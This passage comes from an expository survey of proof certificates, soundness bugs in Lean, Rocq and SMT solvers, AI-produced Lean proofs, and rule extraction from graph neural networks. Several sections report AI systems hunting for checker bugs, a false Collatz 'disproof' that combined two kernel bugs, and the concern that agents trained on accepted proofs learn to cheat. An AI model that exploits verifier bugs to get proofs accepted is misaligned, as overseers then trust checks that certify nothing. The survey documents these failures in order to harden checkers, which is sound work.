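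Philipp extended the SMT solver z3 to produce certificates and applied it to Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 of z3's answers, which covered Philipp's own example programs and the checkers themselves. Certifying the answers and validating the last step of Verus's translation took about as long as running Verus. These results do not show how well the method would work on other people's code, because the certificate format was built for these cases. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications.

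A certificate can be valid but refute a different formula from the one the solver was given. Scripts for SMT solvers can make an assumption and later withdraw it. Philipp found that a new solver, Sundance, ignored the withdrawals. On a script whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, Sundance answered "unsatisfiable" and produced a certificate that a verified checker accepted. Every step was valid, but the formula it refuted still included the withdrawn assumption. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original script itself and compare it with the formula the certificate refutes.

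Pseudo-Boolean certificates consist of inequalities between sums of variables that each equal 0 or 1, which makes counting arguments short. For example, suppose three pigeons each need a hole, but there are only two holes, and each holds at most one pigeon. Adding the pigeons' requirements gives at least three placements, and adding the holes' limits gives at most two, which is a contradiction. The length of a proof that uses only ordinary resolution on clauses grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. CakeML also has a verified checker for pseudo-Boolean certificates, cake_pb.

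These certificates can also show that a solution is the best possible, by combining a solution with objective value c with a proof that no solution has a lower value. Philipp added certificates for both kinds of claim to clingo, a solver for a form of logic programming, using pseudo-Boolean steps where the proofs required counting. Writing the proofs increased solving time by about 16 percent. Of 15,693 runs that attempted a proof, 31 produced no valid one, leaving the user without a certified answer.

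Neural-network verifiers use similar arithmetic to try to prove that no input in a given range makes a network produce a forbidden output. A typical network is mostly linear, with the exception of units called ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network computes y = 1 + ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y is always below 3. If x is at least 0, then y = 1 + x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, then y = 1. The certificate is a tree that splits on the sign of x, with multipliers at the end of each branch that rule out y ≥ 3.

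Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou in 2022. They tested it on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where it produced proofs in almost all cases with little slowdown. Large networks remain hard to verify even with certificates, because the number of branches can double with every ReLU. The certificates also describe the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding in a deployed system could break a property that holds only by a tiny margin.

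### Language models as provers

A language model that writes Lean proofs is another untrusted solver, and the Lean kernel checks its proofs. If a proof fails, the model can use the error message to try again. Failed attempts do not weaken the evidence from a proof that passes.

Current models do well under this arrangement. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three AI agent systems on 161 programming problems from the CLEVER benchmark. For each problem, the agents had to write a specification and a program and prove in Lean that the program was correct. By the benchmark's own standard, the best system solved 59 problems, compared with one in the original evaluation. Success rates reached 96.2 percent on problems where the supplied material had no errors. Lean's kernel could not detect errors in this material, and Sosso and colleagues found probable mistakes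 in 80 of the reference specifications.

The largest proofs are now far too long for people to read. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recalls that his own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and that he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He compiled it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean source code can run arbitrary programs and nobody had read this code.

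### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of its input is 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

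The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks, following the questions in Buzzard's post.

The formal statement had to be right. Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced this definition, so it was public well before the proof existed, and nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

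The code also had to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and that they obtained the same exported proof file.

Next, the communities checked whether the code proves that statement and not a similar one, because a redefined symbol could easily go unnoticed in 17 million lines. They wrote a short file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, then used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. Both found an exact match.

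Finally, several checkers had to accept the proof itself. The communities ran them on the exported file, which lists definitions and proof expressions but contains no programs to execute. Therefore, malicious code in the source files could not interfere with the check.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides a 61.6-gigabyte export of the proof. The checker nanoda, written independently in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. The theorem depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean, so the proof has no hidden extra assumptions.

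Some runs initially failed for reasons unrelated to the proof. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one of the definitions, but a newer version accepted the proof. Lean4Lean reached its default step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks on the University of Waterloo's computers. All the modules compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on. The checks covered both the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

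Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, each have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This kind of evidence had not been available for Lean before. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean checkers that summer. People had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted.

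Breitner's earlier attempt applied the certificate approach to the checker's own steps. Each time the checker simplified an expression or worked out its type, it would also prove in a small system of set theory that the step was correct. This would have justified every step of each proof the checker accepted, without showing that the checker was correct in general. The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it. For a 17-million-line proof, verifying the checker once was more practical than having it justify every step.

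On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines and the same theorem statements. Rubinstein compiled all 794 modules, and six kernels accepted the result in a five-hour run. The people checking this version could do so from scratch, without needing to know how it related to the longer one.

A person can still learn very little from the certificate about why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI models. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

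## Soundness failures found in working proof checkers

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. People usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of False, a formula that is false in every model, because any other statement follows from it. Most checkers in daily use have no soundness proof like those for Milawa and Candle, and people have found soundness bugs in many of them. In 2026, AI systems began to find such bugs too, and one helped produce a false proof that passed two separately written checkers.

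### Flaws in the logic, in the code and outside the kernel

The variable-renaming bugs that Harrison described in HOL provers were flaws in the code, since the logic itself was sound.

Isabelle's best-known bug was in its rules for definitions. A user could declare a truth value c without defining it, introduce a type T whose members are "true" and c, and then define c as "T has two different members". If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions among constants but missed those that passed through a type. Kunčar and Popescu (2015) proved in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* that a check covering both constants and types keeps the system consistent.

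PVS, a prover from SRI International, has no small kernel. Its trusted base includes large decision procedures that settle many goals automatically, and a mistake in any of them can make PVS accept a false statement.

Rocq has the most informative public record. Coq's list of critical bugs, in the edition for version 8.20 (when Rocq was still called Coq), goes back to version 8.0 and has 56 entries. Six bugs were still open, 49 were fixed, and one more was fixed but probably harmless. The 49 fall into these groups:

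| Part of the system | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Deciding by computation whether expressions are equal | 19 |
| Universes, the levels that stop a type from containing itself | 7 |
| Typing of particular constructions | 6 |
| Axioms and specifications in the libraries | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Primitive projections, which extract fields from records | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Most of these are programming errors. One version of the code confused the constructors of a type with more than 256 of them. Another translated names in a way that made True and False the same. The size of the first group supports the view that having to compute makes kernels for dependent type theory riskier than HOL kernels.

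A few entries concern the logic itself. For example, one library's axioms about real numbers contradicted an optional setting of the type theory. A kernel that applied every rule correctly could still derive False from the two together, so a second program that implemented the same rules would also have accepted the proof.

Rocq has also had repeated problems with its guard checker, which ensures that recursive definitions terminate. The version 9.1 highlights in Rocq Prover (2025) include a fix for guard checking that had led to inconsistencies. Another bug, introduced in version 8.20, lasted until 9.2.0. VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint via Unchecked Cross-Calls* explains that part of the check covered only functions that call themselves and missed calls between functions defined together. Rocq could therefore accept a number equal to its own successor, the same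 contradiction that Milawa avoids by requiring a termination proof.

Other flaws are outside the kernel. Rocq's command Print Assumptions lists the axioms and unsafe settings behind a theorem, and people use it to decide whether to trust a proof. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a case where the command doesn't show that someone switched off the universe check. The kernel applied the user's setting correctly, but the report misleads later readers. Coq's list already included this flaw, which dates to version 8.6, and noted that Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the resulting file.

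Some of these bugs survived for years. Developers introduced one mistake in the typing rules in May 2006 and fixed it in January 2014. Carneiro explains that ordinary testing misses soundness bugs because they are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. Many of the bugs on Coq's list require a special plugin or a hand-made file to trigger, so mathematicians doing honest work were unlikely to run into them. That is less reassuring when a program writes proofs by trying millions of variations and keeping whatever passes.

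### AI systems that look for proofs of False

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq, two in the Lean checker nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. These counts depend on how well one model searched as well as on how many bugs each program had, so they don't show how the three programs rank by safety.

The result for Lean did not last long. On July 22, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the official kernel. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). The kernel checked that the values of definitions and theorems contained no free variables, meaning variables that nothing in the expression introduces. It did not run this check on opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs.

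To exploit this bug, an attacker needed to run a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is Lean code that constructs definitions and proofs and can pass them directly to the kernel. Lean's developers pointed out that such a program already had cruder ways to make the system accept a bad proof. For proofs from untrusted sources, they recommend a tool called comparator, which takes an exported proof and compares its statement with a trusted one. The July 22 bug did not affect comparator, but the bug that became known three days later did affect it.

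### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Kumar was not trying to deceive mathematicians. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 essay credited to Max and Thomas, he published it as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle, and anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick.

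The bug was in Lean's treatment of inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because "tree" appears inside another type, "list". Lean's kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type for lists of trees and checking that type.

Some types have a phantom parameter, which appears in the type's name but in none of the data that its members contain. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped any phantom parameter and never checked the expression that the user had supplied for it. That expression could therefore have the wrong type, which was enough to prove False. In a postmortem excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, called this an implementation bug and not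 a hole in Lean's theory. Lean's ordinary front end does check the expression, so only a metaprogram that bypassed the front end could reach the bug.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean skipped, but a different bug made the older version of nanoda accept it in Kumar's proof. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

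How the AI system arrived at this combination is uncertain. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both discoveries happened around the same time because models had become strong enough to make them.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. In their notes on that version (2026), they advise people who check possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean, and promise to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

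The investigation then found more problems. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0, dated August 10, 2026, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. The notes classify five of them, including the two July fixes, as corrections of soundness problems and a sixth as a possible one. Most of the rest add precautionary checks. Two of the five soundness problems affected comparator: the Collatz bug and a bug in how the kernel recognised expressions that might denote the type of propositions.

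In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis instead of relying on Lean's kernel alone. But the number of tools can overstate the number of independent checks. In its report on Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic (2026) counts comparator and nanoda as two independent external checkers. Comparator is useful for checking that a proof establishes the right statement, but in July it shared two soundness bugs with Lean's official kernel, so nanoda provided the main protection against such bugs.

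### Correct kernels with mistakes around them

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, an invalid proof based on a mismatch in Lean that the company found while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Lean has two versions of a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string: a logical definition, which proofs refer to, and compiled code, which runs faster. The two gave different answers for positions far outside the string, and nobody had proved that they agree on every input.

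The "proof" combined an axiom that records the answer of compiled code with an ordinary proof of the opposite. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and anyone who listed the axioms would have seen that the proof depended on the compiler. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Szeider's theorems about colouring numbers rely on the same kind of axiom, but nothing suggests that the string bug affected them.

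A verified compression program provides an example from ordinary software. In March 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk, described how a general-purpose AI system had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and then proved the new code correct "for every possible input". One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, states that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

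This is a strong guarantee about files that the program compressed itself. On its own, it does not cover files from elsewhere, including those that an attacker might send. (A program whose two functions simply copied their input would also satisfy it.)

Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip by fuzzing, or running it on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, recounts how Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then let the agent attack it. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. They found no memory errors in the Lean application code but led to the discovery of two bugs elsewhere.

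The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. The runtime did not check for overflow when calculating how much memory to reserve, so the size of an extremely large request could wrap around to a small number. The program would then write past the end of the reserved memory. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime is correct.

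The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. The program used the size stated in an archive without checking it against the actual file size, so a false value could make it run out of memory and crash. No theorems covered this part, and a better kernel would not have revealed the bug because its cause was a missing specification.

Gopinathan compares these results with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. In both cases the proofs seem to have worked for the code they covered. Fuzzing is also useful alongside proof because it can show where the proved part of a program ends.

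### Fuzzing solvers and neural-network verifiers

SMT solvers have far more code than a proof kernel, and researchers have found soundness bugs in them in much larger numbers. To recognise a wrong answer, a tester needs to know the right one. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, constructed formulas whose answers they knew in advance. For example, x > 0 and y < 0 are each satisfiable. If z stands for x + y, we can replace x with z − y and y with z − x to get

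z − y > 0 ∧ z − x < 0

Any solutions to the original formulas also solve this one when z = x + y, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong. In four months of testing the solvers Z3 and CVC4, this method found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of them soundness bugs.

OpFuzz, a second tool by the same researchers, swapped operators in existing formulas, such as < for ≤, and looked for disagreements between solvers. In a year it found 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 soundness bugs. The certificates that Philipp added to Z3 would catch many wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, because the solver would have no valid certificate for them.

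Neural network verifiers also have a problem with rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer cannot store the sum exactly, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A verifier and a deployed network may add the same numbers in different orders and so get different results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) used this effect to build networks with a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour and that a supposedly complete verifier missed.

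Testing these tools for soundness is hard because nobody knows the right answer for many difficult networks. SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, uses networks trained to misbehave on particular inputs that are hard to find with the usual attacks. A verifier that certifies such a network is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in established verifiers, so a verifier's result may be only as reliable as its own unproved code unless it also provides a certificate.

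### Smaller kernels, more kernels or verified kernels

The Collatz case revived a dispute about how to make proof checkers more reliable. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do, but acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that "a new and monstrous bug" could turn up there tomorrow.

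HOL provers support this objection. They also let users define types such as trees, but code outside the kernel constructs these types from simpler ones and proves the properties they need. A mistake in that code makes the construction fail rather than producing a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, including the nested ones involved in the Collatz bug. Moving them out of the kernel would be difficult because computation in Lean's type theory relies on them. Breitner has begun work on a compromise, described by Max and Thomas, that would translate Lean's inductive types into simpler forms. A verified kernel for a simpler theory could then check each translation.

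De Moura and the organisation that develops Lean put more weight on having many kernels. In a June 2026 talk, Lean (2026) lists several kernels written in three programming languages and argues that disagreements between them reveal bugs that no kernel would catch alone. To encourage this, in January 2026 Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs different checkers on the same exported proofs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Lean Kernel Arena* that by late February the site had five checkers, three of them complete, and that writing test cases had already exposed problems in the two complete external ones.

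Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on both valid proofs and faulty ones that they must reject. Its *Checker "nanoda"* reports that in late November, nanoda rejected all 97 faulty tests and accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones, and declined to give a verdict on the other two. It checked all of Mathlib in 16 minutes, less than half the time the official kernel took, so using it as a second checker adds little time.

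Another 30 tests have no agreed answer. On some of them, nanoda and Lean4Lean give one verdict and a newer checker, kiota, gives the opposite. Breitner had raised this difficulty at the start, because the official kernel was almost the only specification available. When two checkers disagree, someone has to decide whether one has a bug or the difference is harmless. For example, an early version of nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. This did not let anyone prove False, but the official kernel rejected them, so nanoda's author added a check to match the kernel.

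The third option is a soundness proof for the checker, like those for Candle and con-leche. Such a proof would have ruled out the missing checks in the Collatz case, because a kernel that skips those checks cannot be proved to accept only well-typed expressions. The proof requires a written account of the logic that is separate from the program. Thomas would like Lean to have such an account, instead of a logic defined by whatever the kernel accepts.

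The proposals can support each other. A smaller kernel is easier to verify, and a clear specification makes disagreements between kernels easier to interpret. Makarius, a long-time Isabelle developer, proposed on a mailing list to combine a common definition of HOL, an independent implementation of a programming language (perhaps the verified CakeML), and an independent proof checker built on both. For proofs by powerful AI systems, though, a completed soundness theorem is the strongest of the three proposals because it covers attacks nobody has thought of, whereas adding another unverified kernel only means the attacker has to find another bug.

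### How independent are independent checkers?

Even an imperfect second checker can help a great deal in catching honest mistakes. If each of two checkers accepts one in a million of the flawed proofs that people submit by mistake, and their failures are independent, only one in a trillion of those proofs will get past both.

This calculation fails if one checker is a translation of the other into another programming language. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its code for inductive types was translated from the kernel's. Rocq's coqchk exposed one serious bug when a developer ran it on a large mathematics library, but according to Coq's list, it shared at least two others with the kernel. Even separately written checkers can share a flaw if their developers all treat the official kernel as the specification or test on the same examples.

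The calculation also fails for an AI system that searches for proofs that pass. However rare these proofs are, the system needs only one, so its success depends on whether every checker has a bug that it can exploit at the same time. If each of four checkers independently has such a bug with probability 1/2, all four do with probability 1/16, which is lower than 1/2 but far higher than one in a million million. Kumar's proof combined two unrelated bugs, so the bugs need not resemble each other. A joint attack is still harder than an attack on one checker. In July it required an outdated version of nanoda, and the updated version rejected the proof.

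Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether such an attack will succeed. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and they need 48 hours or more to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max expects this because companies reward models for accepted proofs during training, and such training has often taught models to cheat.

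Thomas also expects AI systems to find and exploit more bugs, but thinks people will notice. Fake proofs tend to fail when someone examines them in an unexpected way. For instance, if we write the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean's front end reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. The exported proof is also a file of plain data that cannot run code, so people can keep it and recheck it with programs that did not exist when the AI system was searching for a way past earlier checkers.

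## Whether trained networks carry out sound inference

We prove a set of rules sound by checking each rule, but a trained network has no list of rules to check. It represents its input as numbers, and each layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function such as ReLU. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, and nobody chooses what an individual weight means. To prove that the network never goes from true premises to a false conclusion, we have to prove that a numerical function has some property for every input it could receive.

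Testing a network on every possible input is rarely feasible. If a logic puzzle has 30 statements and any subset can serve as the known facts, there are over a billion versions (2³⁰) even with the rules fixed. Induction can still help, but it has to run over the layers of the network instead of the lines of a derivation. This requires a property of the numbers the network computes that holds at the input and is preserved by the arithmetic of every layer. Researchers have found such a property for some networks that work on graphs.

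### Reading rules out of a graph neural network

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts such as Full(a), which gives an entity a property, and Feeds(b, a), which relates two entities. Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, so people train graph neural networks to predict the missing facts. In the simplest version, each entity starts with a list of numbers, one for each property, set to 1 if the graph records that the entity has that property and 0 if it doesn't. Each layer updates an entity's numbers using the entity's previous numbers and those of its neighbours. The network derives a fact if the corresponding number in the last layer reaches a threshold.

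Datalog is a language of if-then rules about such facts. For example, this rule means that a full tank is at risk if a valve that feeds it is open:

Full(x) ∧ Feeds(y, x) ∧ Open(y) → AtRisk(x)

A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible graph, the network derives every fact that the rule derives.

Suppose a one-layer network gives each tank 0.6 points if it is full and another 0.6 if at least one open valve feeds it, and derives AtRisk for any tank with at least 1 point. To check the rule Full(x) ∧ Feeds(y, x) ∧ Open(y) → AtRisk(x), we give the network a graph with only the facts Full(a), Feeds(b, a) and Open(b). Tank a scores 1.2, so the network derives AtRisk(a). This one test is enough for all graphs, because any graph to which the rule applies contains the same three facts, perhaps with other names, and further facts cannot lower the score. The rule Full(x) → AtRisk(x) fails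 its test, because a tank that is only full scores 0.6.

This shortcut works because the network has no negative weights. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, proved that it works for any number of layers. Adding a fact to the graph changes some inputs from 0 to 1. If no weight is negative and the function applied after each sum never decreases as its input grows, raising a layer's inputs never lowers its outputs. By induction over the layers, adding facts never removes a conclusion. Datalog rules have the same property.

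Their networks also take the maximum over an entity's neighbours, where many others take the sum. With sums, a rule can fail when two of its variables refer to the same entity. For example, a network might score a tank by adding 0.6 for every open valve that feeds it and ignoring everything else. Two open valves give a score of 1.2, which is enough to put the tank at risk, but one gives only 0.6, which is not enough. The rule "if y and z are open valves that feed x, then x is at risk" is therefore unsound for this network, because y and z can be the same valve. Adding the condition y ≠ z makes the rule sound. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) shows that rules with such conditions can describe networks that use sums.

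Tena Cucala and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks that use the maximum. Each such network has a finite set of rules that derives exactly the same facts as the network on every graph. The number of layers and their width limit how complicated these rules can be, so a program could in principle list every candidate and test each one. The full list can take too much computation to produce, but they say that a representative part of it can usually be computed. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends rule extraction to networks that pass their results to a separate function for scoring possible links.

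A complete set of rules makes the ordinary induction proof possible again. Someone who knows the subject can check whether each rule is true. If they all are, the network never derives a false fact from true ones.

### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

Most developers let training produce negative weights as well. Suppose our first network also subtracts 0.5 for every open drain. If we add one open drain to the test graph, the score of tank a falls from 1.2 to 0.7, and the network no longer derives AtRisk(a). The rule is now unsound, as is every other rule that concludes AtRisk(x), because enough open drains will bring the tank's score below the threshold however many points the rule's conditions guarantee.

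Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, call such an output unbounded and give a method for detecting it from the weights. They applied the method to a popular design, the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), in a version that sums over neighbours. To make the task easy, they took graphs of relations between words or entities, added the consequences of simple rules such as R(x, y) → S(x, y), and trained networks to predict the added facts.

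Two networks with almost the same test accuracy can differ greatly in what we can prove about them. On the dataset with the most added facts about words, the unrestricted network was 99.66 percent accurate, but all its outputs were unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for it, including the rules that had generated the data. The result was the same in every experiment with unrestricted training. When Morris and colleagues instead set all negative weights to zero after each training step, accuracy on the same dataset was 99.67 percent, and 98 percent of the rules that had generated the data were sound.

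The proof that an output is unbounded attaches many extra entities to the graph, and real data may never contain a graph like that. The finding therefore rules out a guarantee for all graphs, but it does not show that the network often makes mistakes on ordinary ones.

Withdrawing a conclusion when facts are added can also be correct. For example, a full tank may not be at risk if it has several open drains, but Datalog without negation cannot express that exception. Morris and colleagues tested such cases with a dataset that mixed ordinary rules with rules of the form "R(x, y) gives T(x, y) unless y has the relation S to something". They compared unrestricted training, training without negative weights, and three intermediate settings. The intermediate settings repeatedly set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs could not decrease as facts were added.

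| Training | Unbounded outputs | Accuracy | Planted ordinary rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 100% | 89.0% | 0% |
| Share above 0% | 90.9% | 79.5% | 0% |
| Share above 25% | 72.7% | 71.1% | 8% |
| Share above 50% | 45.5% | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 0% | 66.9% | 52% |

Here, the guarantee is expensive. Whether to pay for it depends on whether the subject has exceptions, which developers may not know before training.

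### Averages and absurd rules

The original R-GCN averages over neighbours, so a new neighbour can lower the result even if no weight is negative. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, proved that very few rules can be sound as a result.

Suppose the rule about full tanks with an open valve is sound for an averaging network without negative weights. If a full tank has one open valve and m closed ones, the average openness of its valves is 1/(m + 1), which approaches 0 as m grows. The rule still applies, so the score must reach the threshold for every m. Because the network's functions are continuous, the score must also reach the threshold when the average is exactly 0. The network therefore derives AtRisk for a full tank whose only valve is closed, and the simpler rule "any full tank with a valve is at risk", which doesn't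 require an open valve, is sound too.

The theorem extends this argument to a broad class of rules. A sound rule may depend on an entity's own properties and on whether it has a neighbour of a given kind, but any condition on the neighbour's properties is unnecessary. In one experiment, the data came from planted rules of the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). The averaging networks without negative weights reached 100 percent test accuracy, but Morris and Horrocks found an average of 0.4 sound rules per network of the kind they searched for. Summing networks without negative weights had earlier captured all the planted rules, so Morris and Horrocks suggest using sums or maxima when soundness must be provable.

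Some of the sound rules they found are absurd. Networks without negative weights reached 91.5 percent accuracy on a synthetic dataset about universities, but one of their sound rules was "everything is a publication". Publications in this dataset have no incoming links, so the network has to recognise them with no information from neighbours. When no weights are negative, an entity can't score lower than one the network has no information about. A network that classifies such an entity as a publication must therefore classify every professor and department as one too. The networks also learned the sensible rule that research assistants are graduate students and the false rule that all graduate students are research assistants. On a dataset of general knowledge, an average of 29 sound rules had no conditions.

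The rule "Everything is a publication" is sound for the network because it accurately describes something the network computes, even though the rule is false. Such rules are useful for finding mistakes that don't show up in a test score. The soundness of a logic, by contrast, depends on whether its derivations preserve truth.

Sound rules also describe only part of that behaviour. They identify facts that the network is certain to derive, but it may derive others that the rules don't explain. To show that it never draws a false conclusion, we need a complete set of rules, like the one for networks that use the maximum. Some averaging networks have no equivalent set of rules, even in first-order logic. Morris and Horrocks give the example of a network that derives a fact about an entity exactly when at least half its neighbours have some property, a comparison that first-order logic cannot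 express.

They can still explain individual predictions by describing the surrounding part of the graph, including the exact number of neighbours. For the university data, these explanations averaged 25 conditions. Trying the simpler rules first reduced the average to 11.

### Transformers and logic puzzles

Language models are transformers, networks in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between words. Nobody has a method for extracting a complete set of rules from a large transformer, so researchers mostly test small ones on problems whose answers a program can compute.

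In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used puzzles with up to 30 adjectives. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from given facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". A simple program can do this by forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the known facts and repeating until nothing changes. The puzzles required up to six rounds.

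The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. One program chose facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. The other first decided which statements should be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Both could produce every possible puzzle, though with different frequencies. This is how accurate BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, was on puzzles that needed zero, three and six rounds:

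| Trained on | Tested on | 0 rounds | 3 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining gives the right answer however the puzzles are chosen. BERT's accuracy depended on how they were chosen, so it cannot have learned forward chaining. Training BERT on puzzles from both generators did not remove this dependence, and its accuracy fell to 55.2 percent on six-round puzzles from a slightly altered version of the second generator.

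Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In the rules-first data, the answer was "provable" in 49.9 percent of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80. A network can often guess correctly by counting the rules. When the researchers removed most of this correlation from the training data, accuracy on six-round puzzles of the other kind rose from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. But puzzles have many such statistical features, and balancing even three of them at once would have required generating at least 55 times as much data.

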